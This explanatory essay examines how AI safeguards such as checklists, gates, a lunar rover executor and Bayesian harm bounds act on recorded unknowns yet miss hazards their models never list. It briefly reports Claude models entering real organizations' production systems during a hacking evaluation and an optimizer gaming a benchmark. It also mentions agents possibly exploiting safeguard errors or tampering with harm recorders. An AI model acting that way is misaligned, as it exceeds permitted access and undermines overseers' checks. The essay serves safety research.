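# Recorded ignorance and unmodeled hazards in AI safeguards

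## Known gaps, missing constraints and the safeguards that depend on them

In AI safety, a safeguard is a mechanism that takes an action proposed by an AI system and allows it, blocks it, delays it or refers it to a human. Some safeguards record unresolved questions. When one of those questions bears on the next action, the safeguard stops the system, asks a person or calls for a measurement. Some robot planners work this way, as do some of the gates built around language-model agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Because this approach relies on what someone has recorded, it can miss dangers that nobody wrote down.

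A warehouse robot has to put a crate on a shelf. Its checklist has three entries: the crate is in the gripper (true), the path to the shelf is clear (true), and the shelf is empty (unknown). Because of the unknown entry, the robot turns its camera to the shelf, finds it empty, marks the entry true and puts the crate down. The shelf then comes off the wall. The checklist had no entry for how much weight the shelf could hold, so this was never marked unknown and did not prompt a check.

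The safeguard is the checklist and the procedure for reading it. Its model is the set of variables, rules and possibilities it can represent, in this case three statements and the robot's response to each. (To keep the two senses of "model" apart, a neural network is called an "AI model" or a "language model".) A constraint is a condition that must hold for an action to be safe, such as the shelf being empty or the shelf being strong enough. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) defines a hazard in the usual engineering sense, as a condition that can lead a system to harm health, life, assets or the environment. Risk is distinct from hazard because it also depends on how probable and severe the harm is. The weak shelf is therefore a hazard even if this crate is unlikely to bring it down.

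"Shelf empty: unknown" is a recorded gap, an entry in the model that marks a named matter as unknown or uncertain. The weak shelf is an unmodeled hazard. The model has no variable, rule or hypothesis for it, so nothing marks it as unknown. Surfaces that fail under load are a real problem for robots. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit broke through a sulphate crust and got stuck, and months of recovery commands failed to free it (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*).

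### Four conditions

A matter that bears on an action can stand in one of four relations to the safeguard's model.

| Condition | In the shelf case | What the safeguard does |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | The entry reads "empty", and the shelf is empty | Allows the action |
| Recorded gap | The entry reads "unknown" | Stops, asks or measures |
| False belief held as fact | The entry reads "empty", but someone has filled the shelf since the last inventory | Allows the action |
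| No entry | The model contains nothing about load | Allows the action |

The right-hand column follows from how the safeguard works. It checks the value of each constraint listed for the proposed action. If any value is false, it blocks the action. If a value is unknown, it sends the robot to look or ask. If every value is true, the action goes ahead. A false belief gets through because it has the same value as a known fact, and a matter with no entry gets through because the safeguard never checks it. The safeguard cannot treat a missing entry as a warning in itself, because some missing entries, such as the colour of the shelf, are harmless.

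False beliefs have already caused incidents. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests of hacking ability in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered the production systems of three organizations. This happened in three of 141,006 evaluation runs. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, and the models continued to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In this case, isolation from the internet did have an entry, but its value was wrong.

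The two problems also need different repairs. Checking the shelf again corrects an outdated "empty" because the model already has a variable for whether the shelf is empty. It has no variable for load, so someone must add one, along with a rule that ties load to the action, before another check can help.

In *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) make a related argument about AI assistants that take the initiative. They say these assistants treat ignorance only as uncertainty about variables they already have. If a whole dimension of the task is missing, they argue, uncertainty estimates and clarifying questions have "no object to operate on", and a low uncertainty score reflects only confidence within an incomplete picture. They base this on a survey of designs, not an experiment, but for a checklist like the robot's, the argument follows almost entirely from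 how the lookup works.

### The qualification problem

A longer checklist cannot cover every missing constraint, because in practice nobody can list all the conditions for an action to succeed. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A designer can go on adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another.

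Each extra entry also adds work. A potato in the tail pipe will keep a car from starting, but a driver who had to rule that out would have to check the tail pipe before every trip, and still could not be sure that nobody had put one in during the walk back to the driver's seat.

McCarthy proposed leaving the rule open-ended. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program then conjectures that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. This step, which he named circumscription, lets the program act without endless checking. McCarthy acknowledged that the conjecture is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

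An example in the same paper shows how easily a fact can be left out. A program plans to move one block onto another, and its facts list what could prevent the move: one of the objects is not a block, one of them has something on top of it, or the block to be moved is too heavy. If none of these applies, the program concludes that nothing prevents the move. The entry about weight covers only the block being moved, and no entry covers the lower block giving way, which is the same gap as in the weak shelf example.

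McCarthy argued that a program could not solve this problem by giving leaks and missing oars some small chance each, because people usually settle on the normal reading of a situation before such possibilities occur to them. There is then no sample space (no list of possible outcomes) in which a sea monster that swallows the boat has any probability.

Krentsel and colleagues connect the qualification problem to what they call the model gap, the difference between an environment and the model of it. They argue that nobody can generally certify this gap as closed in an open and changing world, because that would be a claim about what the model omits, which reasoning inside the model cannot settle. They make an exception for bounded cases. For example, an 8-bit adder must output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of 8-bit inputs, and a model can contain all 65,536 pairs. However, the certificate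 covers only that property. Timing, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need a larger model, which could have gaps of its own.

### Closed and open worlds

A safeguard also needs a policy for statements that its model can express but that nobody has confirmed or denied. The logician Raymond Reiter described two such policies in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. Formally, the assumption adds the negation ¬P(c) to a database for every statement P(c) that does not follow from the database, where P is a predicate and c is one or more named objects. Under the open-world assumption, the program adds nothing, and a statement stays open until the program proves it or its negation.

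Reiter's example has four teachers, a, b, c and d. The database records that a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If someone asks who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d. The open-world answer is nobody, because no fact in the database proves that c or d does not teach B.

Closed-world reasoning suits an airline's timetable, where an unlisted flight does not exist. It also saves a lot of work, since the negative facts about a domain usually far outnumber the positive ones. But as Reiter stressed, it assumes that one's knowledge of the domain has no gaps. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, uses circuit breakers as an example. The user names only the broken ones, and the system concludes that all the others work. A safeguard with that default would also treat a breaker that nobody had inspected as working.

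Now suppose the robot's model does have an entry for whether the shelf is too weak, but nobody has tested the shelf. A closed-world robot finds no proof of weakness, concludes that the shelf is sound and puts the crate down. An open-world robot has a recorded gap and tests the shelf first, provided that its rule for placing crates refers to that entry. Open-world reasoning is the safer policy here. But if the model has no such entry, the two robots behave the same way. Reiter's definitions range over the predicates and names in the database's own language, so open-world reasoning can treat something as unknown only if that language can state it.

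A safeguard can also treat unobserved facts as unknown while treating its list of constraints as complete. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example, a gate for customer-service agents that change orders and bookings. A ledger stores only the records the agent has read through its tools, so the system does not assume facts it has not observed. Before any tool call that would change something, the gate checks the call against coded rules (12 for retail, 10 for airlines and 6 for telecoms). The gate sends the call back for revision if the ledger lacks evidence that a rule requires, but missing evidence has no effect if no rule requires it.

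The combination of ledger and gate can help a good deal within its coverage, but not everywhere. With the language model Kimi K2.5, it raised the success rate on retail tasks from 57.5% to 70.6%, but the rate on telecoms tasks fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. The gate also lets through a harmful refund that breaks none of the 12 retail rules, however carefully the ledger records facts.

### "Known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns"

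Many writers describe these differences with the terms known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, which Donald Rumsfeld, in *Known and Unknown*, traces to a Pentagon press briefing in early 2002. The terms help with one contrast, since "Shelf empty: unknown" is a known unknown and the load limit that nobody thought of is an unknown unknown. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorted 210 AI safety tests under such headings and found that 170 of them (81%) examine only predefined and well-understood risks, while just 2 look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

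However, the words leave unclear who lacks the knowledge. Yu and colleagues sort risks by what people in the field are aware of and understand. A safeguard depends on its model, which can differ from what those people know. For example, every engineer in the warehouse may know that shelves have load limits while the robot's checklist has no entry for them.

Some machine learning research draws the line between known and unknown unknowns differently. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) use "unknown unknowns" for cases that an AI model gets wrong with high confidence, and "known unknowns" for its low-confidence errors. Their example is an image classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats, which labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. In the fourfold scheme, this is a false belief held as fact. The classifier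 has a category for dogs and features that would identify one. Their method for finding such errors assumes that informative features are available. Without them, they note, no learning algorithm would do better than blind search. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (2020) addresses the harder case in which the data lack a needed feature. The remedy there is to add features, because more labels would not help.

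In a verse from *Knots* (1970), the psychiatrist R. D. Laing treated unrecognized ignorance and false belief as the same condition: "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know". Reiter used the verse as an epigraph in *On Reasoning by Default*. It fairly describes how the robot acts, but the robot's model contains no belief, true or false, that the shelf will hold. Kerwin's essay on medical ignorance, *None too solid*, makes a more useful distinction by listing error (the things we think we know but do not) separately from the things we do not know that we do not know.

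### Forms of the safeguard in AI systems

The most literal way to record ignorance is to mark a fact as unknown. Huang and colleagues' planner for lunar robots treats each statement about its surroundings as true, false or undecided. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) applies the same three values after a software agent has acted. A read-only check reports whether the action had its intended effect, and returns "unknown" when the evidence is inconclusive, for instance because an update has not yet appeared. The paper acknowledges that an incomplete check may pass a partial success as a full one.

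Other systems use a number instead of the flag. In the robot planner of *CoFineLLM* (2025), a language model scores the robot's possible actions, and the planner keeps those that pass a threshold set in advance using calibration examples. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them, or the robot halts if none is right. Because the robot has a known set of skills and works in a known environment, a single remaining action indicates which skill fits the instruction, but it doesn't rule out hazards the planner doesn't model, such as an unsound shelf.

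*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sets its threshold according to whether complete runs of a task succeed or fail. If weak shelves collapse during calibration, those failures count toward the measured risk even though no variable represents shelf strength. But whether the robot asks for help at a weak shelf still depends on its uncertainty being higher there than elsewhere.

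An AI system can also base its requests for help on explicit guesses about what a person wants. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has an AI model propose several possible intentions behind an instruction, such as putting a block into the left hole or the right one, and give each a probability, which lets the robot ask only when necessary. Such signals can be unreliable, however. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A gap may therefore go unrecorded even when it concerns something the model represents.

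People also keep such records. A safety case is a document in which developers use reasoning and evidence to justify the claim that their system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include a list of open doubts about its own claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats identifying hazards as the foundation of such work.

Why do safeguards that act on recorded gaps give no warning of a hazard that has no entry in their models? When is this true, and what can make up for the missing warning?

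## A safeguard that acts on recorded unknowns, worked through

Huang and colleagues' lunar rover is a good case to work through because they published a rule for acting on recorded gaps, a proof about the rule and a large set of trials. The rover works at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole, where an AI model plans its repairs and deliveries. The design treats this planner as untrusted, and a separate program, the executor, decides which of the proposed actions the rover may carry out.

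In one mission, a power unit has tripped because a module inside it failed, and the spare in the inventory is also defective. The only working modules are in units that are still powered. Removing one permanently ruins its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon. A planner short on time could assume that permission will come.

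### The rule

The executor's record holds 355 propositions in repair missions and 368 in deliveries, such as whether a breaker has tripped or a stand is occupied. Each proposition is true, false or undecided. The record starts from surveyed facts, and after that only sensor readings and physical evidence can change it. The base's inventory cannot change the record because it may be wrong, and the planner's assertions cannot change it either. The planner may still use the inventory to guess where things are.

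After the rover puts an item down, its camera may show that the item is on the stand, show that it is not there, or have no view of the stand. If the camera has no view, the entry becomes undecided, even if it held a definite value before.

What the executor does with an undecided entry depends on whether the rover could undo the action with its own skills. Driving, pressing buttons and picking up items count as reversible. Only two actions count as irreversible: pulling a module out of a powered unit, and handing over cargo at its destination, where the item locks in place. The rule has two parts:

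- A reversible action may run unless the record marks one of its preconditions as false.
- An irreversible action may run only if the record marks every one of its preconditions as true.

Let κ be the record and pre(a) the preconditions of action a. A reversible action needs κ ⊭ ¬l for every l in pre(a), while an irreversible action needs κ ⊨ l for every l in pre(a). The requirements differ because a wrong guess does less harm when the action is reversible. For example, reaching for a spare in an empty slot wastes a few seconds and shows the rover that the slot is empty.

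When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the executor looks for the fastest set of measurements that would settle all of them in time. Reading the serial plate at a stand takes 5.7 seconds, and a request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds. If no set would settle them in time, the executor stops the mission and names the action it could not clear.

### What the proof covers

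By Theorem 1, whenever the rover carries out an irreversible action, all of that action's preconditions are true. This holds for any planner and any inventory, however bad.

The theorem depends on Assumption 1, which has two parts. First, an action changes only the propositions listed as its effects, and measuring changes nothing. A few propositions, such as the state of a breaker, can change by themselves, but not between the last telemetry reading and the action that follows it. Second, sensor readings and conclusive evidence are correct.

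Every definite entry in the record is correct whenever the executor consults it, and the proof is by induction. The record contains only correct entries at the start. Sensor readings and conclusive judgments about actions add correct values, while an inconclusive judgment is recorded as "undecided", which makes no claim about the proposition. Propositions that an action does not affect stay the same in the world and in the record. Telemetry refreshes the propositions that can change on their own just before each check. Since the executor admits an irreversible action only if all its preconditions are recorded as "true", the preconditions of every admitted irreversible action are in fact true.

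Huang and colleagues conclude that engineers no longer need to verify a neural network and can qualify sensors and evidence thresholds instead. This is a gain because engineers can test sensors before launch. But the theorem covers "its preconditions", a list that somebody wrote, and neither part of Assumption 1 requires that list to be complete.

### What the tests measured

Huang and colleagues first ran tests in a sampled world, a fast program that draws the outcomes of actions at random under fixed rules for the equipment. They varied how often the planner made a faulty proposal, such as moving an irreversible action to the front of the plan, and how often the inventory was wrong, with both rates ranging from 0 to 100%. In 21,000 trials with correct sensor readings, the executor let through no hazardous action, which they define as an irreversible action carried out while at least one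 of its preconditions is false.

They compared this with a rule based on an older planner, FF-Replan, which lets any action run unless a precondition is known to be false. Under that rule, the rover carried out a hazardous action in 7.4% to 8.3% of trials, depending on the planner's fault rate. The faults made little difference. Even with none injected, only 48 of the 1,938 plans that contained an irreversible action included a measurement before it, because the rule lets the planner assume that unknown preconditions are true.

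A replay of all 2,033 hazardous trials under the FF-Replan rule showed what the system had known about the false precondition:

| State of the false precondition | Trials |
|---|---|
| Undecided, because nothing had ever tested it | 1,405 |
| Undecided, after an inconclusive judgment | 616 |
| Taken as true from a false inventory entry | 12 |

Recorded gaps thus account for 2,021 of the 2,033 trials, or 99.4%. Requiring "known true" instead of "not known false" stops all of them, which is very strong evidence for the rule when gaps are recorded. The table cannot have a row for a hazard with no entry, because the definition of a hazardous action counts only the preconditions on the list.

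The next test was 58 runs in a physics simulation, with the AI model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as planner. In normal operation, the planner proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23. Under the FF-Replan rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous. In two of the eight, the rover pulled a module from a powered unit. In the other six, it transferred cargo to a stand that was already occupied, and each time the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover cannot pick it up.

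The protection also holds under some violations of Assumption 1. In the physics simulation, 0.72% of sensor readings were wrong. In the sampled world, there were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. A wrong reading does harm only if it settles a precondition of an irreversible action.

### Removing one precondition

The handover requires that the rover has verified which item it is carrying and that the destination is unoccupied. As a thought experiment, which Huang and colleagues did not run, suppose the engineers had written down only the first precondition and had given the record no proposition about whether the stand is occupied.

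The rover arrives at the habitat with a container of supplies, but another container is standing where the supplies should go. With the full list, the executor finds "destination unoccupied" undecided and orders a plate reading. The reading shows the other container, and the planner moves it first. With the shortened list, the executor looks up the cargo's identity, which is already verified. No precondition is left undecided, so the executor orders no reading and the rule allows the handover. The cargo falls, as it did in the six simulated handovers onto an occupied stand.

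Theorem 1 is still true. Every precondition on the list held when the rover let go, and the proof does not assume the list is complete. The count of hazardous actions would also stay at zero, since it uses the same list. Detecting the loss would require a measure that does not depend on the list. The experiments had one, a separate evaluator that counts a delivery as successful only if the cargo rests on its destination.

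Something similar happened in five of the 58 real runs, when an item came to rest off every stand and the rover could not recover it. The count of hazardous actions was still zero because the model classifies actions by their intended effects. Dropping an item is not an intended effect of picking it up or putting it down, so the model treats both actions as reversible. Longer lists of preconditions might not have prevented the drops, which were failures of grip and placement, but the model did not represent those failures either.

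*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a general account of this limit for gates on software agents. Its running example is an assistant that sends email and moves money under rules such as a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. Ray proves that a deterministic gate can enforce a policy exactly when every violation becomes definite after a finite number of actions and the gate's registers and counters can recognize which sequences of actions are still acceptable. The gate then refuses any action that would complete a violation.

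Such a gate is sound relative to the stated policy, but Ray states that "certified" does not mean "universal semantic safety". For example, a transfer to a fraudster complies with the policy if it stays under the daily cap. Ray also requires a gate to be transparent, meaning that it never alters a sequence that complies with the policy. A handover onto an occupied stand complies with the shortened list, so a transparent gate would have to let it through.

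### A planner that lost some of its rules

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, removed rules from a safeguard and measured the result. Their system, VIRF, checks a language model's plans for household tasks against a set of logical rules. It approves safe plans and sends unsafe ones back with an explanation. If it lacks the information to decide, it returns "unknown" and asks the user. In one test, the experimenters marked the chemical contents of a spray bottle as unknown, and VIRF asked a question every time.

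The rule book has 114 entries. An AI model drafted 92 of them from safety documents, with experts checking each one, and the rest comprise nine rules about actions and 13 hand-written rules of common sense. On 210 kitchen tasks in simulation, the share of plans with a hazardous action was:

| Version | Hazardous plans |
|---|---|
| Full rule book | 0% |
| Hand-written rules only | 1.0% |
| Rules drafted from documents only | 11.0% |
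| Language model with no checker | 11.9% |

Without the hand-written rules, the checker was barely better than no checker at all, even though it could still return "unknown". Wu and colleagues ran these tests on scene descriptions that a person had corrected, so few facts were missing and the difference comes from the rules. The number of rules is also a poor measure of their coverage. On these tasks, the 13 general rules prevented far more than the 92 specific ones, which covered dangers the tasks rarely tested, such as chemical mixtures and spoiled food.

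A rule can cover hazards that nobody listed individually. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave. VIRF would not flag this if no rule applied, but a rule against microwaving living organisms would cover the cat without mentioning cats. A general rule that every support must be free before the rover puts anything on it would likewise have saved the shortened handover. Such general rules considerably reduce the number of unmodeled hazards but do not eliminate them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that VIRF "cannot protect against risks that are not captured within those rules". The user's answers do not fill this gap, because they add facts about the scene, not rules.

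### Faults with hidden causes

Some results from the lunar experiments also seem to support the opposite conclusion. In six of the sixteen missions, the cause of a fault lay outside the declared propositions. In one of these "hidden-cause" missions, a closed radiator shutter made a power unit overheat, so it tripped again 30 seconds after every reset. No proposition linked the shutter to the trip. The rover still completed all 18 standard runs of the hidden-cause missions, while two conventional control systems with prewritten procedures completed none in their original form.

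A system with an incomplete record can therefore still succeed, but here the success came from the planner, an AI model that detected the failed reset, identified the cause, opened the shutter, waited for the unit to cool and tried again. The rule allowed these reversible attempts, but it would also have allowed reversible attempts based on a wrong diagnosis. Huang and colleagues likewise say that Theorem 1 still holds in these missions, but that whether the rover finishes depends on the planner.

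The failures from hidden causes were also easy to detect and did little harm. A failed reset showed up in telemetry within seconds and caused only a delay, whereas a handover onto an occupied stand shows no sign of trouble until the cargo is on the ground.

The planner's general knowledge did not reliably protect the handover. An AI model can know that a stand should be empty, and a better one might check every time. But under the FF-Replan rule, the model in these experiments handed cargo over onto the occupied stand in two of the three runs of that delivery in which nobody had tampered with its plan. The theorem is also meant to hold for every planner, so its guarantee cannot depend on what a particular planner knows.

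### Two worlds with the same record

The shortened handover is one case of a general argument. A safeguard bases its decision on the proposed action and its own record, including any stored history. If every entry in that record is the same whether the stand is empty or occupied, the safeguard will make the same decision in both cases. Allowing the handover permits the harm when the stand is occupied, while blocking it prevents a safe and useful action when the stand is empty.

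Deciding at random does not help. A safeguard that allows the action with probability q does so in both worlds. It misses the hazard with probability q and blocks the safe action with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

This is the extreme case of another theorem that Ray applies to gates. For any fixed body of information, each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of rules can beat. More information can lower that minimum but does not always. For the handover, adding a variable for whether the stand is occupied would help, but better reasoning about the existing variables would not.

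How much this matters depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the stand is occupied, given everything in the record. Let B be the benefit of a successful delivery and L the loss if the cargo falls, and let blocking be worth zero. Allowing the handover then has an expected value of

(1 − p)B − pL,

which is positive only if p is less than B/(B + L). Ray arrives at the same threshold for a single decision, and adds a correction for cases where blocking changes what the agent tries next.

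Suppose B is 1 and L is 50, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If 1% of stands are occupied, allowing the handover is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so it is the better policy. If 5% are occupied, allowing it is worth 0.95 − 2.50 = −1.55, and blocking is better. The record is the same in both cases and does not contain p. A designer could estimate p from past deliveries, but the estimate would only help choose one policy for all stands that look alike.

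Over 1,000 deliveries with ten occupied stands, allowing every handover yields 990 − 500 = 490 units, and blocking every handover yields nothing. If the rover had a variable for whether the stand is occupied, and a plate reading to set it, it would make the 990 safe deliveries and lose no cargo. That would yield 500 units more than allowing every handover, minus the units deducted for the readings.

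### Where the argument stops

The argument requires the record to be the same in both worlds, but it will often differ, because a recorded gap can be a sign of an unrecorded hazard. For example, a badly surveyed corner of the base may have many undecided entries and also many stands with stray items on them.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 deliveries involve a recorded gap, and that eight of the ten occupied stands are among them. The probability of an occupied stand is then 8% where there is a gap and about 0.2% elsewhere. A safeguard that blocks only the deliveries with a recorded gap makes 898 deliveries and loses two loads, for a total of 798 units. That is much better than 490, even though no entry records whether a stand is occupied.

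This benefit is easy to lose because it depends on what happens after the stop. If the safeguard measures the undecided entry, finds it true and goes ahead, the eight occupied stands are as dangerous as before. The stop protects the cargo only if it is final, or if someone notices the other container while dealing with the original question. Such a discovery is plausible because a plate reading in the lunar system shows both whether a stand is occupied and which item is on it, so a check made for one purpose can reveal something else. But an executor that always measures with as few resources as will suffice has fewer chances to discover hazards this way.

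The argument is compatible with blanket caution. A safeguard that blocks everything avoids every hazard that its own actions could cause, including unnamed ones. This is the right choice if the potential loss is large enough. With L at 10,000 and B at 1 in the formula, a probability of 0.01% is just about enough to justify blocking. Denying actions by default, or limiting a system to reversible ones, applies the same idea more selectively. A system that weighs many hypotheses about the world may also hold back without a specific rule, if at least one hypothesis includes the harm.

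Such a safeguard can block too much, however. Ray had 23 AI models judge 132 instructions, 35 of which were violations, and set a blocking threshold for each model to certify a miss rate of at most 5%. All 23 thresholds blocked everything, partly because half of 35 violations is too small a sample to certify so low a rate with this method. A designer with little evidence about a hazard has the same problem.

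Caution can even prevent the measurement that would resolve a doubt. Huang and colleagues also tested a rule that requires verified preconditions for every action, including reversible ones. It let through no hazardous actions, but in 328 trials the mission used up its planning attempts. In nearly all of these, the system had not established whether the rover was holding something, or what it was holding. The rover needs an empty gripper to read a serial plate, but emptying the gripper requires a stand that is known to be free, and finding a free stand requires reading a plate.

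### Whether anyone can certify the list

The dilemma disappears if the occupied stand cannot occur, or if the record distinguishes every case that can. A designer might try to establish this by proving that the list of preconditions is complete, but Krentsel and colleagues hold that such a proof is generally unattainable in an open and changing world.

Their framework concerns software that an AI agent revises until an evaluator accepts it. The evaluator checks the software against written requirements, using a model of the environment where it will run. Besides the model gap, they describe a requirement gap, the difference between what people want and the written requirements. In one of their examples, an optimizer was supposed to speed up a data store. It raised throughput about sixfold by keeping only a seed and regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on request, instead of storing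 the data. This involved a requirement gap, because there was no written requirement that the store preserve whatever a client puts in it. It also involved a model gap, because real values are not predictable like those in the benchmark.

They distinguish both from an evaluation gap, in which the evaluator accepts software that breaks the written requirements in a case that the model covers. A sound proof can close an evaluation gap. Theorem 1 is such a proof for the lunar executor, because it covers every planner and every inventory within the declared model. The deleted precondition is an example of the model gap. The people at the base have said that they want the cargo on the stand, but the model wrongly implies that handing over the right item is enough to put it there.

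Krentsel and colleagues consider several ways of certifying that a model omits nothing important. Adding detail produces a larger model that could also omit something important. A formal description of the real world would be another model with the same problem. Testing in the real world brings in outside evidence, but many relevant conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and some do not exist yet. Adding reviewers does not help if they all work from the same documents, because they inherit the same omissions.

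Krentsel and colleagues' point that reasoning inside a model cannot show what the model omits is close to a matter of logic. A proof runs the same way from the two-item handover list as from the one-item list, so it cannot show which list is adequate. Their broader conclusion is about certification and is easy to overstate, because a model may be complete for its purpose even though nobody can prove it. Years of successful handovers would be good evidence that few serious conditions are missing. Krentsel and colleagues accept this and recommend narrowing the gaps with evidence from deployment. They warn about people taking a proof to cover more than it does. A sound proof over a bad model, they write, "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively", which is a form of false assurance.

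Their exception, the 8-bit adder, fits the same-record argument because its model contains every possible pair of inputs, so no two cases that call for different outputs share a record. Nobody has such a list of everything that could spoil a handover on the Moon. The sampled world of the 21,000 trials was bounded like the adder, since a program can produce only the failures written into it. The rover dropped things in the physics simulation, which was less neatly bounded.

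## Caution across many hypotheses about the world

A safeguard could consider many complete descriptions of how the world might work, give each one a probability, and block any action that would do harm under a plausible description. It would not have to rely on a list of preconditions. Nobody would have to write down that the shelf must be able to hold the crate, as long as some of the descriptions included shelves that fall.

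In Bayesian statistics, each such description is a hypothesis, and the hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the system can give any probability. A hypothesis's prior is its probability before any data arrive, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. To calculate the posteriors, the system multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

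### The most alarming plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use such posteriors to derive a limit on risk. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. Adopting the most alarming forecast avoids this but lets a single implausible theory block everything, so they take each theory's plausibility into account.

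Let w(τ) be the posterior of hypothesis τ, and h(τ) the probability of harm that τ gives for the proposed action. The safeguard picks the hypothesis τ̃ with the largest product w(τ)h(τ) and uses h(τ̃) as its estimate of the risk. If τ* is the true hypothesis, its product cannot exceed the largest one:

w(τ*)h(τ*) ≤ w(τ̃)h(τ̃).

If the data are independent draws from one distribution and τ* has a nonzero prior, τ* eventually has the highest posterior in the class. From then on, w(τ*) ≥ w(τ̃), so the true risk h(τ*) is no higher than the estimate h(τ̃).

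An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. To handle this, Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all hypotheses ranked above it. The risk estimate is the highest h(τ) in this set. Unlucky data can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ times that prior, the true hypothesis stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

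In the warehouse shelf example, suppose the class has two hypotheses and staff have already loaded the shelf four times without a collapse.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of collapse per crate | Posterior after four crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 0.1% | 98.5% |
| Weak | 20% | 50% | 1.5% |

Averaged over both hypotheses, the risk from the next crate is 0.9%, so a safeguard that accepts risks of up to 2% would allow the action if it used the average. With α at 1%, however, "weak" is still in the set, so the cautious estimate is 50% and the safeguard blocks the action.

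If the shelf really is weak, "weak" stays in the set with probability at least 1 − 0.01/0.2, or 95%. If the shelf held a fifth crate, the posterior of "weak" would fall to 0.8% and "weak" would be removed from the set. A weak shelf holds five crates about 3% of the time.

### A world with no prior probability

Now suppose a water leak is loosening the shelf's fixings. The shelf behaves like a sound one for ten crates, and the eleventh has a 90% chance of bringing it down. If the class contains only "sound" and "weak", the set contains only "sound" after ten crates, and the estimated risk is 0.1%. More data cannot help, because "leak" has a prior of zero and its posterior therefore stays at zero. The theorem remains true, but it requires a positive α smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. That product is zero here, so no such α exists.

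The outcome changes if the designer moves 2% of the prior from "sound" to "leak". The ten crates fit both hypotheses equally well, so they don't favor "sound" over "leak", and the posterior for "leak" is now about 2.5%. The leak hypothesis enters the set, the estimate rises to 90% and the safeguard blocks the crate. The designer didn't need to write a rule about leaks, but did have to include a world in which the shelf falls after a run of successes, although a catch-all category might reserve some probability for such worlds.

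Considering many hypotheses improves on a checklist because an unlikely hypothesis can stop an action even when all the evidence so far is reassuring. Bengio and colleagues apply the same point to the instrument that records harm. "The signal shows whether harm occurred" and "the signal shows whether the system recorded harm" make the same predictions while the recorder works. With a small enough α, both hypotheses very probably stay in the set until the recorder fails. If tampering with the recorder counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the safeguard could block even the first attempt to tamper.

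Bengio and colleagues tested the approach in a game in which an agent pulls one of ten levers on a machine that explodes if a payout is too high. Payouts depend on ten unknown weights, each 0 or 1, which gives 1,024 hypotheses with equal priors. They averaged results over 10,000 games of up to 25 moves. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a safeguard that used the average risk, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

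The experiment measured how much performance was lost to caution, but the true weights were always among the 1,024 hypotheses, so it did not test what happens when they are missing. Even a safeguard given the true weights allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk on each move, because 25 such moves carry about a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. Five of them are to limit overcaution, estimate posteriors efficiently, search efficiently for the cautious hypothesis, turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability, and correct for errors in the neural networks that would approximate all this, since an agent might learn to exploit those errors. The remaining problem, which bears most directly on omissions, is that a complete theory of the world is too large to compute with. They hope for bounds that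 use partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for one hypothesis that is right about everything.

### An agent that respects precedent

The best reply to the zero-prior problem is to make the hypothesis class very large. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) does this for an idealized agent that learns from rewards. The agent's class can contain, roughly speaking, every world whose probabilities a computer program can approximate. A class this large provides the sample space that McCarthy said did not exist, one in which the sea monster has a probability.

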